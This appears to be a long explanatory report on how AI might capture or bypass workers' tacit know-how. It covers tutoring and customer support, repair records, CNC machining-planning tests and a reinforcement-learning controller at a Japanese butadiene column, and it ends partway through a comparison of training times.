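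Generative AI has spread unusually fast among individuals. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Overall, it had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, but its use at work had grown only about as fast as that of the personal computer. The survey included factory workers, but it measured their individual use of AI rather than their plants' reliance on it. A technician who asks a chatbot about a noisy pump counts as a user, even if the plant has no AI in its control room.

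## Getting know-how out of experts and their records

Long before chatbots could answer technicians' questions, companies tried to put experts' know-how into software by asking the experts for it. The resulting programs, called expert systems, held if-then rules such as "if the pump is hot and the oil level is normal, suspect the bearing". *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) traces them to two programs of the 1970s: Dendral, which identified chemical compounds, and MYCIN, which diagnosed infections. In the 1980s many industrial companies built their own.

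### Interviewing the expert

A knowledge engineer would interview an expert, turn the answers into rules for a program, test it on some cases and ask the expert why it got any of them wrong. In the mid-1980s, Campbell Soup wanted to keep the know-how of Aldo Cimino, who had looked after its giant sterilising cookers for over 40 years and would soon retire. Engineers from Texas Instruments interviewed him over several months and turned his answers into about 150 rules for the plants to consult.

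Knowledge engineers also asked experts to think aloud as they worked, or used cognitive task analysis, which breaks a job into the decisions it requires. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that all these methods depend on how well experts can explain their own reasoning. The methods also take so much labour that an organisation can cover only a small part of what its experts know, and the results may be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Researchers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

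*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend repairs, gives some idea of how quickly experts' know-how can be written down. It uses rules for finding faults in the equipment of large buildings, written by engineers who each had 10 to 15 years' experience. The engineers started with 18 rules for 3 types of equipment. After seven years of use and 11 major updates, they had 118 rules for 16 types, which raised the average from six rules per type to about seven. A veteran technician surely knows more than that about a cooling unit, though a few rules may have been enough to catch most of the faults worth catching.

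### Working out the rules from what experts did

A language model can extract know-how from behaviour data instead of interviews. Cho and colleagues tested this on maths tutoring, using 700 short online exchanges between tutors and young children that another team had collected. Each ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given instead. The team that collected the exchanges had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy.

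Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced a guide with eight steps. They then registered a plan for an experiment and recruited people in the United States who had never tutored maths. Each person replied to five mistakes, with one of four guides or with none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were, and did the same for the experts' replies to the same mistakes:

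| Guide | Novices | Average points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| By GPT-4o, without seeing any exchanges | 85 | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| From the interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o from the exchanges, with no limit on steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who used the eight-step guide did about as well as the experts, and about half a point better than novices who used the experts' own account of what they do. That half-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it came from the scores for caring. The usefulness of the replies, meaning how well they helped children find and correct their own mistakes, did not differ significantly between the two guides.

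The eight-step guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of that group's replies opened with something like "Good try". The experts could easily have described this step to an interviewer, but the guide based on their interviews listed encouragement as just one of about ten possible strategies. Like the short lead on Collins's laser, what GPT-4o recovered could have been written down but hadn't been. A model that reads hundreds of replies can pick out a habit that the expert takes for granted.

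Other results were less impressive. In a separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, it scored about as well overall with general teaching tips from two university websites as with the eight-step guide. The guide made its replies more useful, but the tips made them at least as caring, so the advice that helped the novices most was already free online. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The study did not measure whether children learned more.

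The method also needs enough examples and a capable enough model. Guides based on one to three exchanges gave unstable results, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older, weaker model, did no better with the guides it extracted.

Tutoring by text suits this method unusually well. The tutor sees only the words on the screen and acts only by replying, so the model can read everything the tutor saw and did. A refinery control room, with its screens and logs, comes fairly close to this. Welding is much less suitable because a welder watches the molten metal and adjusts his hand, and a log may record neither. Even if a model identified what he was doing, an eight-step guide wouldn't give a beginner a steady hand. The method should therefore work best for the decisions in physical work, such as which fault to check for first, and much less well for the movements.

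### Copying the best customer-support agents

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the same idea in a real workplace in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A software company gave its customer-support agents an assistant, based on an early GPT model, that suggested replies during customer chats. The agents could use, change or ignore the suggestions. A 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 agents, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems on average. Ide (2026) cites this figure in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* as an example of AI making workers more productive.

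The less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, while the best gained little or nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the highly skilled ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a similar experiment at Alibaba, interprets this as evidence that the assistant was spreading the better agents' methods.

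For these newcomers, the assistant replaced at least four months of learning on the job, and nobody had to interview the experts. It did little for the experts themselves, presumably because it had learned from people like them. The average gain was also far below the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect when AI brings ordinary workers up to the level of the best. A current model would probably do better than one from the early 2020s, but support agents, like tutors, do nearly all their work in text. A fitter would still have to describe the machine before the assistant could suggest anything.

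### Questioning employees and watching repairs

Where no behaviour data exist, software can interview staff. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an AI agent that finds out what a company's data tables mean by asking its employees. The agent starts with a table's name, its column headings and the company's organisation chart. It questions junior employees first, to avoid bothering their bosses, then anyone they recommend. After each answer it revises its description of the table, looks for gaps and chooses its next question.

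In 864 simulations, the agent recovered the complete description 94.9 per cent of the time. It didn't always need to reach the one specialist who had known everything at the start, because it could piece the facts together from colleagues who had each learned a few. However, language models played the employees, who always had time to talk, had no reason to withhold anything, and could already put everything they knew into words. Zuin and colleagues show that software can find facts scattered around an organisation, but not that it can draw out a machinist's skill.

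Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference*, used videos instead. They chose three repairs from iFixit, a website of repair guides, which involved replacing an iPhone's battery, another phone's display and an old games console's speaker. Specialists listed more than 90 operations in the videos, with the tools and parts for each. Language models then read transcripts of the narration and recorded the tools and parts mentioned. Everything the models recorded was right, but they found only 57 to 81 per cent of the tools. When asked to work out what else each operation must have involved, the models found over 90 per cent and still made no false additions.

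At one point the narrator tells viewers to lay a small bracket back over some connectors but doesn't mention a tool. One model inferred that the job needed tweezers because people usually use them to handle small brackets and screws. The video shows the technician using tweezers.

The model was given only the transcript, so the tweezers came from its training data, not from the technician. That works for phones because millions of people repair them and many have written about it, but it wouldn't work for a fact about one press that only its operators knew. The specialists' list also covered tools and parts but not how hard to push, which is more difficult to learn. Lamazzi and colleagues have begun to use the system for assembling the motorised spindles of machine tools, but haven't yet tested whether workers can do a job from its instructions. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the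 cheapest commercial model they tried cost about $5 per hour of video.

Some manufacturers have recorded experts' movements directly. In 2017, the Japanese companies Daikin and Hitachi announced a system that captured how skilled workers brazed air-conditioner pipes, including how they held the torch, so that trainees could compare their own technique with the experts'. Such an announcement shows that a company can record the movements, but not how much sooner trainees master them.

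Xerox's Eureka project has a better record, although it didn't use modern AI. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that repair technicians rely heavily on rules of thumb and on what colleagues tell them. Xerox let its service engineers write up their own solutions to machine problems, had others check them and made them available to everyone. It involved the engineers throughout the design and found people in each area to promote the system. Kernan Freire and colleagues report an estimate that Eureka saved Xerox $100 million. The gain seems to have come from asking the engineers, which Xerox's earlier efforts had neglected to do, and from giving them something useful in return.

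### Why repair logs teach so little

Most plants have years of maintenance records that could supply behaviour data, but the entries can be too brief to show how a fault was diagnosed and fixed. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a month of records from a rice-processing plant where staff had 40 characters to describe each job. A typical entry reads "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", meaning that someone changed a bearing on the dryer elevator in the parboiling section. The records list the parts used and what they cost, but mostly leave out the symptoms, the cause and what the technician did.

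A model can't learn to diagnose faults from records like these, however well it reads the abbreviations. One elevator at the plant needed three jobs within a month: a new bearing, a new sprocket and "general maintenance". An experienced technician might have suspected a common cause, but the records didn't link the jobs. Staff had also labelled some bearing replacements preventive maintenance and similar jobs repairs.

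Raj built a system that extracts what it can and asks people about the rest. If a machine has failed at least twice in the same way and fewer than half of those failures have a known cause, the system asks the technician who has worked on them most often what usually causes the failure and how to confirm it. Answering takes much less work than writing down everything he knows, and the questions target the gaps that are costing the plant money.

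Raj tested the system on a year of computer-generated records designed to be as messy as the real ones. Across 28 questions about the cause of a fault, the system's first answer was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the plant's own cause column. These results are optimistic, as Raj acknowledges, because the program that generated the records also planted the patterns the system had to find. Simple hand-written rules extracted the facts more accurately than a language model did, so Raj used the model only to fill gaps and flag doubtful entries.

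Better records would help only with what people noticed and could describe. If a technician replaced a bearing because the elevator sounded wrong, a complete record might read "abnormal noise", which wouldn't help software recognise the noise. *Transforming Remanufacturing Automation with Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI for restoring used products, attributes the lack of research on AI for repair work partly to the difficulty of obtaining and organising operational data and know-how.

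### What operators would and wouldn't share

Kernan Freire and colleagues spent two years testing AI assistants at two European detergent factories that wanted experienced operators to pass on what they knew to newer ones. In the first trial, operators wore headsets and told a researcher playing the assistant how they had solved problems. In the last trial, they could question a GPT-3.5 chatbot that searched the factory's documents and other operators' reports. The researchers analysed 251 comments from about 40 operators, technicians and managers. They didn't measure output, so the study is much better evidence about obstacles than about benefits.

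The factory's workers had useful know-how that was not written down. One participant said that a few hours a week went on problems that someone had already solved. Another operator had restarted a stuck line by pouring water over a canister, a trick that was in no manual. The written instructions dated from 2003 or 2004, the system for reporting problems was unreliable and often unused, and the tablets that the factory had bought for documentation seven years earlier had never been widely used.

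Operators were mostly happy to share fixes for breakdowns. They were much more divided about sharing how they tuned the machines to run faster. Tuning depends on the temperature of the building, the raw materials and how much a product foams, and one operator said everybody had their own approach. Managers wanted a single best practice. They had seen large differences in speed between experienced operators, which suggests that at least some operators could learn from the others.

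Managers said some operators hid what they knew to protect their position. Some operators strongly denied this, saying they already shared enough or that running the line left no time for reports. The researchers couldn't determine who was right. But operators had a reason to prefer poor records, because they could say the data were wrong when a manager asked why a shift had produced so little.

One assistant used cameras to work out which machine an operator was standing beside. The cameras recorded only anonymous outlines of people's bodies, managers had no access to the data, and the workers' council had approved the cameras. Somebody still put a sticker over one of the lenses. The researchers took the sticker as a refusal and switched the tracking off, although the factory's managers wanted them to continue.

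Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts much the same conflict, in which people who hand over their local knowledge lose bargaining power. But a company can reduce it. Most of the operators accepted the collection of sensitive data as long as managers couldn't see it, and those keenest to contribute were experts whose jobs already included training newcomers. Offering operators job guarantees or a share of the gains might reduce the conflict further, though the study didn't test either.

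Time lost to such disputes counts as delay from missing know-how, because in a fully documented plant nobody would need to persuade the operators. Some other problems at the factories don't count, because they would have been the same even if the operators' knowledge had all been written down. Operators sometimes waited 30 seconds for an answer because the wireless network was poor, and the researchers had to connect the assistant to outdated systems that didn't work with each other.

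### When fewer novices learn from the best

AI could also reduce the amount of know-how available to capture. Novices have traditionally learned by doing routine work beside an expert, and companies often automate this work first. In Ide's model of what might follow, each expert runs projects that consist of *N* routine tasks. Machines can do *I* of them, and the expert hires novices for the remaining *N − I*. Novices learn the skill of the expert they work for, and later become experts who train others.

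Output grows over time because only the more skilled experts take on novices, so each generation learns from the better part of the last. In the long run, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

*(N − I)^θ*

Here *θ* is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If each expert trains more novices, the best ones reach a larger share of the next generation.

If machines learn to do more of the routine tasks, output rises at once because they do those tasks better than novices. But the best experts then hire fewer novices, and the other novices have to learn from less skilled experts. With Ide's illustrative values, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by about 68 per cent, but its growth falls from 30 per cent per generation to about 10 per cent. After three generations, output is slightly lower than it would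 have been without the new machines. Ide's discount rate suggests that a generation is about ten years, so this would take about 30 years.

This can happen even if the total number of jobs for novices doesn't fall. Novices would pay to stay with the best experts if they could, but they have no money and can't borrow against skills that a lender couldn't verify or repossess. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, so the experts have too little reason to keep them on.

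Ide also describes ways automation could have the opposite effect. If machines save experts enough time, each expert could run more projects and train more novices in total. New technology could create new tasks for novices, and automating work that teaches them nothing would do no harm. AI might also teach novices directly. In the customer-support study, agents who had used the assistant remained more productive when it was temporarily unavailable, which suggests they had learned from it and weren't just copying its suggestions.

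The evidence so far comes mostly from offices. Ide cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment held steady. Nobody has yet tracked whether the displaced juniors ended up with worse mentors. Another study, in Brazil, found that AI seemed to displace younger administrative workers but help younger production workers. Factories may therefore have more time than law firms or banks before this becomes a problem.

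The effect in the model is also too slow to delay AI much over the next few years. It matters more for plants that automate the apprentice's work now and the expert's later. If a machine shop uses robots to load its machines and stops taking apprentices, it may have nobody left to film or question when its last machinist retires.

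## What language models know about machining

A company that has lost its last machinist could still ask a language model, which has learned from machining textbooks and machinists' forum posts. Machining means cutting parts from solid metal or plastic. A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutting tool, while a mill spins the tool against a clamped workpiece. Most modern machines use computer numerical control (CNC), which descends from the punched-tape method of the 1950s, and follow a list of movements called G-code. Before cutting starts, somebody has to decide how to hold the part, which cuts to make in which order, and which tools and speeds to use. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software then helps work out the tool's path. Between April 2025 and November 2026, several people tested how much of this work AI could do.

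### A thin brass rod

Adam Karvonen is an AI researcher who has machined prototype parts for rocket engines. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, from April 2025, he asked the leading models of the time for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a lathe and a mill. The part was a thin rod with a thread, two flat areas on opposite sides and some small holes drilled into its side. He thought most machinists in a prototype shop would consider it routine.

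Most of the models couldn't describe the part correctly. They missed the flats or reported holes that weren't there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, which let Karvonen judge its plans separately from its reading of the picture. It usually proposed clamping one end of the rod in a block, machining the other end, then turning the block to drill the last hole. But the block was gripping the end where that hole belonged, so no drill could reach it.

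Gemini also failed to account for vibration. The rod was more than ten times as long as it was thick, and machinists take special care once that ratio passes three. A tool pressing on such a thin rod bends it or makes it chatter (vibrate rapidly against the tool), either of which spoils the surface and the dimensions. When Karvonen asked about chatter, Gemini recommended a tailstock, the usual support for the free end of a long part, but its pressure can bow a brass rod this thin.

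Karvonen's own method was to start with a bar three-quarters of an inch thick and cut it to the finished diameter of three-sixteenths in one deep pass. Because the tool moves from the free end towards the clamp, it is always cutting right beside metal of the full thickness. The stiffness of a round bar rises with the fourth power of its diameter, so a bar four times as thick is 4⁴ = 256 times as stiff. The deep cut pushes harder on the part, but the extra stiffness more than makes up for it. Textbooks usually recommend several light passes, which push less, but each one thins the whole rod, so the last passes press on something long and flexible. Karvonen's method turns about 94 per cent of the metal into chips, which hardly matters for one small part.

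Karvonen blames the models' failures on missing data. Machinists don't write down everything they consider when they set up a part, because it is quicker to teach a newcomer at the machine. Programmers don't record all their reasoning either, but they leave behind code and its revision history, which models can learn from. The equivalent detail in machining is how the tool, the metal and the forces interact, which is hard to digitise.

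This explains the missed deep pass better than the clamping error. A model is unlikely to suggest the deep pass if nearly everything in its training data recommends light cuts. Yet the trick takes only a sentence or two to write down, and models trained since April 2025 may well have learned it from Karvonen's article. The clamping error was a failure of spatial reasoning, and more shop knowledge might not have fixed it. Anyone who pictures the setup can see, without a mentor's help, that a drill can't reach a hole inside a clamp.

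He was unsure how long the problem would last. Practice on real machines is expensive, and he did thousands of dollars' worth of damage in his own early years. Plans are also hard to score automatically, because a defect may show up only years after the part leaves the shop. But he thought progress might be quick, because perhaps nobody had yet put much effort into the problem. CAM software can already simulate most cutting accurately, so it could produce practice data, and AI systems that do AI research might find ways to learn from far fewer examples. When he tried newer models in 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, some read the part better, but he saw little or no progress in spatial reasoning. His test was informal and used only one part and one judge.

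### Two lathe drawings

Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, used stricter scoring in a 2026 weekend project, *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Andy gave leading models engineering drawings of two parts and asked for a list of lathe operations in a fixed format. A program then ran about 30 to 50 pass/fail checks on each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts and whether the final diameters were within tolerance.

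A machining plan usually has to be completely correct to work, because one mistake ruins the steps that follow. If the plan doesn't include resetting the machine's position readout after trimming the end of the bar, every later length is wrong. A few errors are harmless, such as choosing a four-jaw chuck instead of a three-jaw one, which only takes longer to set up.

The models produced some workable plans for the easier part but none for the harder one. On the harder part, they often reasoned at length without reaching an answer the program could score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was especially prone to this.

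The models showed more practical sense than Karvonen's results might suggest. Andy tried to trick them with a bar that was big enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for holding it and cutting it off. Every model rejected the bar every time. Many of their mistakes were lapses on tasks they could do. They left the end of the part unsupported, though they had used the support correctly elsewhere, or they mixed up a 12 mm diameter and an 8 mm one.

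Such lapses compound, as in Kremer's O-ring model. A model that passed each of 40 checks 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get only 13 per cent of its plans entirely right. In practice, forgetting one support makes a plan fail several checks at once, so Andy expects scores to jump when models start applying certain skills consistently.

Andy also let the models review their own plans, and in one version gave them 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. This didn't improve their scores. If the models had mainly lacked facts, the hints should have helped a little. The models may have had more trouble keeping track of the metal's shape from one cut to the next.

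Newer models still have difficulty reading drawings. On *LED-BENCH* (October 2026), a test that uses large engineering drawings, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score for mechanical drawings, at 59 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent, so progress is fast, but a machine shop couldn't rely on either model. The shop can avoid much of the problem by giving the software the designer's 3D CAD model instead of a drawing.

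### Leaving the geometry to ordinary software

*MillBill* (2026), from November, describes a system that starts from such a computer model and plans how to mill the part. The language model in it never has to calculate a coordinate. The system works like this:

1. A neural network labels the faces of the part as belonging to holes, pockets, slots and so on, and ordinary software measures them.
2. The software chooses which sides to cut from, allowing for the length of each cutter and the width of the holder that grips it.
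3. The software drafts a standard plan of operations, tools and speeds.
4. The language model revises the plan. It can use only the 75 cutters in a library, and the software keeps its speeds within the machine's limits.
5. The software calculates the tool's path, writes the G-code and simulates the cutting.
6. The software compares the simulated part with the design and corrects what it can. It sends the remaining errors to the language model, which chooses from a fixed list of remedies.

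The system makes at most three attempts at each setup and keeps the best. On one part, the first attempt cut too deep over 7.5 per cent of the surface. The language model removed an operation meant to take off sharp edges, and the second attempt left 99.9 per cent of the surface within tolerance.

The language model is Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. A shop with enough computing power can therefore run it without sending customers' designs to an outside company. The developers compared MillBill with AI agents that received the same files and tool library but had to write their own programs to work out the geometry and the G-code. All of them planned the same 100 parts, from an online library, and a simulator measured how much of each part's surface came out within 0.1 mm of the design. On average, the results were:

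| System | Within 0.1 mm | Cut too deep | Metal left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| MillBill's software with no language model | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Agent built on GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Agent built on Qwen3.8-27B | 7.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |

On its own, Qwen scored lower than the 10.6 per cent it would have got by leaving the metal uncut. The same model was part of the best system, in which other software did the geometry.

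The gap between MillBill and GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public models, is less impressive than it looks. The Astra agent could spend only $2 on each part and never saw a simulation of its program, whereas MillBill could correct itself. With only one attempt, MillBill would have averaged 95.6 per cent. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, the Astra agent scored slightly higher, with 90.2 per cent to MillBill's 89.3. On one part it left excess metal almost everywhere, which lowered its average by about a percentage point. The code-writing agents mainly made mistakes in converting coordinates for cuts from the side and in allowing for the size of the tool. These are calculation errors, and seeing the simulated part would probably have exposed many of them.

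General models have improved a lot. In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?* (2023), GPT-4 was given the code that exactly defined a simple disc with bolt holes and a square pocket, but it wrongly identified some of the holes as being on a curved surface. Three years later, the Astra agent could write its own programs to analyse much more complicated parts and then cut most of their surfaces correctly in simulation.

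### How far written rules can go

The most informative result in the table is the 97.0 per cent that MillBill's software achieved with no language model. Its standard plan follows ordinary shop practice: cut flat reference faces first, remove most of the metal, finish the surfaces, make the holes, then take off the sharp edges. The plan normally uses the largest cutter that fits and sets speeds with formulas that account for the material and the cutter. Adding the language model made 43 parts better and 23 worse, for an average gain of about a third of a percentage point.

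For the shape of the part, a modest set of explicit rules and a lot of geometry replaced nearly all the know-how the job required. This is what Cowan, David and Foray's view of tacit knowledge would lead us to expect, since so many shops need to plan milled parts that people found it worthwhile to write down how. Where someone has already programmed the rules, a language model's knowledge of standard practice adds little, however good it is.

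However, the scoring favours rules. The simulator treats the metal and the cutter as perfectly rigid, so it leaves out bending, vibration and tool wear. It doesn't check threads, whether anyone could clamp the part, or whether the tool would hit the clamp. A program that passes in simulation may therefore fail on a real machine, as *MillBill* acknowledges.

Given these omissions, the score of 97.0 per cent would be the same if the language model had chosen better cutter speeds than the standard plan, or much worse ones, because a rigid cutter removes the same metal at any speed. A simulator like this would also rate Karvonen's deep pass no higher than a series of light ones, and it wouldn't penalise Gemini for its impossible clamp. It tests the part of machining that engineers have found easiest to put into formulas, and very little of what Karvonen had to learn from mentors.

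Engineers have been automating this planning with rules for decades, but shops still depend on human experts. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based planning software can make planning two to ten times as fast but is brittle. An average of 97 per cent also wouldn't satisfy a customer who ordered a part accurate to 0.1 mm everywhere, because on average three per cent of the surface would be wrong.

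### Where the training data come from

A model could learn some of what the rules leave out from records of what machinists have done, such as the programs that real shops have used. Andy suspects that old hard drives in the world's machine shops hold an "incredible" set of training data: drawings and inspection results paired with the G-code that made the parts.

Researchers have largely had to work without records from commercial shops. In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a system on about 50,000 computer-generated jobs, based on standard families of parts, to choose milling operations and tool paths. They also collected more than 2,000 records of real machining and, with help from 50 experts, selected 800, which they used only for testing. The records came from laboratory machines, not commercial shops.

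The system did worse on the real jobs than on the computer-generated ones, leaving behind about 18 per cent of the metal it should have removed, compared with 4 per cent. It had trouble with narrow features and overlapping pockets. It still coped fairly well with real parts after learning only from artificial ones, which is encouraging for Karvonen's idea of using simulated data. But Zhou and colleagues measured the results on a 4 mm grid, which is far too coarse to show whether a part was accurate enough to use. They also didn't model cutting forces, wear or chatter, and they acknowledge that the real records cover only a limited range of shop practices and clamps.

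They also removed the information about earlier cuts that the system uses to work out each tool path. The system still got the whole sequence of operations right in 83 per cent of cases, almost exactly as before, but its score for removing the right metal, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 to 0.31. A plan can therefore list the right operations in the right order and still produce a bad part. Marking only a written plan, as Karvonen and Andy do, could miss this.

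Even a complete archive of a shop's programs would show that a programmer had chosen a slow cut but not that a faster one had made the part vibrate. Sensors can supply some of the missing information. *Innovations in High- and Ultra-precision Machining* (2026) describes a system that detects this kind of vibration, called chatter, and automatically works out how hard the machine can cut before chatter starts. The system took much less time and labour than earlier methods and produced labelled data for training AI, which are in short supply. A shop that can measure a machine's limits may not need to ask an experienced machinist, who knows them partly by ear.

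### Cutting real metal

Programs written by language models are tested on real machines much less often than in simulation. Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, explains why even a correct program can go wrong on a real machine. A previously safe tool path may cause a collision if someone has changed the clamp or put in a slightly larger block. The machine's motors also lag a little behind their instructions, and the spindle may not run perfectly true.

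OwnYourAI, which sells AI services, summarises one trial in which researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the G-code for an aluminium car part, aiming for a smoother surface and a shorter machining time. They cut three parts with the original program and three with ChatGPT's version on the same type of commercial mill. ChatGPT's version was faster and gave a smoother surface, but the parts were unusable because they didn't follow the design, and ChatGPT had given no warning. A second-hand summary of such a small trial is weak evidence, especially about newer models. A geometric check like MillBill's should also have caught missing features before anyone cut metal, so this failure is little evidence of what language models know about clamping or vibration.

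Shops already use AI in a more limited way. CloudNC, Theo Saville's company, sells software that helps machinists program their machines. Saville told Fortune (2025) that deciding how to make a part involves about 30 smaller problems, including vibration, heat and the build-up of metal chips. CloudNC trained small AI models to solve one problem each and combined them with more standard software. The company says more than 1,000 machine shops and machinists use the product (*CloudNC announces CAM Assist is now used by over 1K machine shops*, Robotics 24/7). General-purpose agents are at an earlier stage. The makers of ENCY, another CAM program, announced a closed trial of one in April 2026 (*AI in CAM just changed forever*, Laser Focus World, 2026).

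As with early numerical control, shops can use this software without first capturing all their machinists' know-how, as long as the machinists stay. Uncaptured know-how is a bigger obstacle for a shop that wants to rely on people who have never been machinists.

Hadrian, an American company that makes precision parts for defence and aerospace, hires factory technicians with little or no experience and trains them itself. In 2025 it hired 45 of 893 applicants, according to a case study by American Compass. Hadrian's *The Future of American Production* says the company's software interprets designs, automates much of the manufacturing and inspection, and helps to train technicians in 30 days or less. If so, a new technician at Hadrian can become useful far sooner than a traditional apprentice. But the company chose about one applicant in 20, and the 30 days don't include the time its engineers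 spent putting their own know-how into the software and the machines.

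## AI that learns to run chemical plants and chip processes

Hadrian's engineers had to put their know-how into the software themselves, but AI in a chemical plant or chip factory might be able to skip that step. Sensors there already record much of what happens, and software can train on a simulation of the process until it performs well. If this works, it won't matter whether operators can explain their skill.

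### Two valves in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan, partly from butadiene, which a distillation column separates from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay close to a set level, or the quality of the butadiene suffers. Waste heat and steam keep the column hot, and operators tried to use as much waste heat as possible because steam is expensive. Rain or snow could disturb the column by suddenly cooling the outside air. Conventional automatic control couldn't handle these conditions, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 conference talk by the company's Yoshiro Sakura.

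In August 2020 the plant, which then belonged to the chemical company JSR, began a project with Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. It went like this:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column. Yokogawa (2022) says they used the plant's design information and Sakura says they used plant data, so they probably used both.
2. A reinforcement-learning program practised on the simulator until it could control the valves well.
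3. Engineers checked the program against past and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy savings unclear, they went back to training.
4. For six months the AI only suggested valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.
5. On 17 January 2022 the AI took direct control. It ran the column for 35 days without an operator taking over and without making any butadiene that failed the specification.

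After a maintenance shutdown, the AI ran the column for most of another year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, in a year when the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. This figure comes from the companies and covers only the steam that kept the liquid at the right level, not the whole plant's steam. By the time of Sakura's talk, the AI had been in use for more than four years, and he attributed no problems to the model.

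The AI runs closed-loop control in routine production, replacing work that had depended on operators' experience. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can sometimes control a process without a record of what the operators know.

### What the plant's staff contributed

The project still needed people who knew the plant, even though nobody had to turn the operators' judgement into rules. They chose the problem, supplied detailed information about the column and assessed whether the AI was safe. Designing the score that the program learned from also took knowledge of the process. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called the design of this score the key to reinforcement learning. A program scored only on saving steam might let the liquid level drift, so somebody who understands the process has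 to decide how much drift to accept for a given saving.

Even if the veterans couldn't explain how they ran the column, they could tell whether the AI's instructions, such as a proposed valve setting, seemed right. Similarly, a police witness can pick out the right nose from a set of pictures without being able to describe it.

However, the AI did more than reproduce the veterans' skill. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Another says that the AI can operate both valves at the same time, which a person can't, and that staff can gain new know-how by watching it. The AI had developed what Talamàs calls machine tacit knowledge, and staff were learning some of it.

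Researchers who grow thin films of gallium oxide, a material for electronics, have deliberately done something similar. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, they used software to find good equipment settings and then extracted rules from the results. An experimenter who chose the settings by hand, following the resulting strategy, nearly matched the software's best film in 58 runs.

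ENEOS Materials said in 2023 that it would look into using the AI on other processes. The staff hoped to try it on polymerisation, the next stage of making rubber, but expected this to be difficult. In December 2025 a Yokogawa consultant said the company had started looking at other parts of the site. But the report of Sakura's talk, more than four years after the 35-day run, doesn't mention a second unit.

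Missing know-how may not be the reason. The team had looked for a job that conventional control couldn't do, that kept operators busy and that had useful data. Sakura said they didn't want to replace automatic control where it already worked well. One plant may have few other jobs like that.

### How long the trials take

The time needed to learn by trial and error is roughly

*trials needed × time per trial ÷ units working in parallel*

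In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa says its algorithm needs about 30 trials. Other kinds of reinforcement learning can need thousands. Suppose a trial is one day of running the column and the simulator runs 100 times as fast as the column, so a simulated day takes about 14 minutes. The table compares this with a factory that makes one batch a day on each of four lines, and with a brewery. The brewery's time per trial comes from Beer Connoisseur's *Brewing Smarter*, which reports that each physical test of fermentation at Craft Bank, a Japanese brewery, used to take about a month.

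| Where the AI learns | Time per trial | 30 trials take | 3,000 trials take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the column simulator | 14 minutes | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| The real column | 1 day | 30 days | 8 years |
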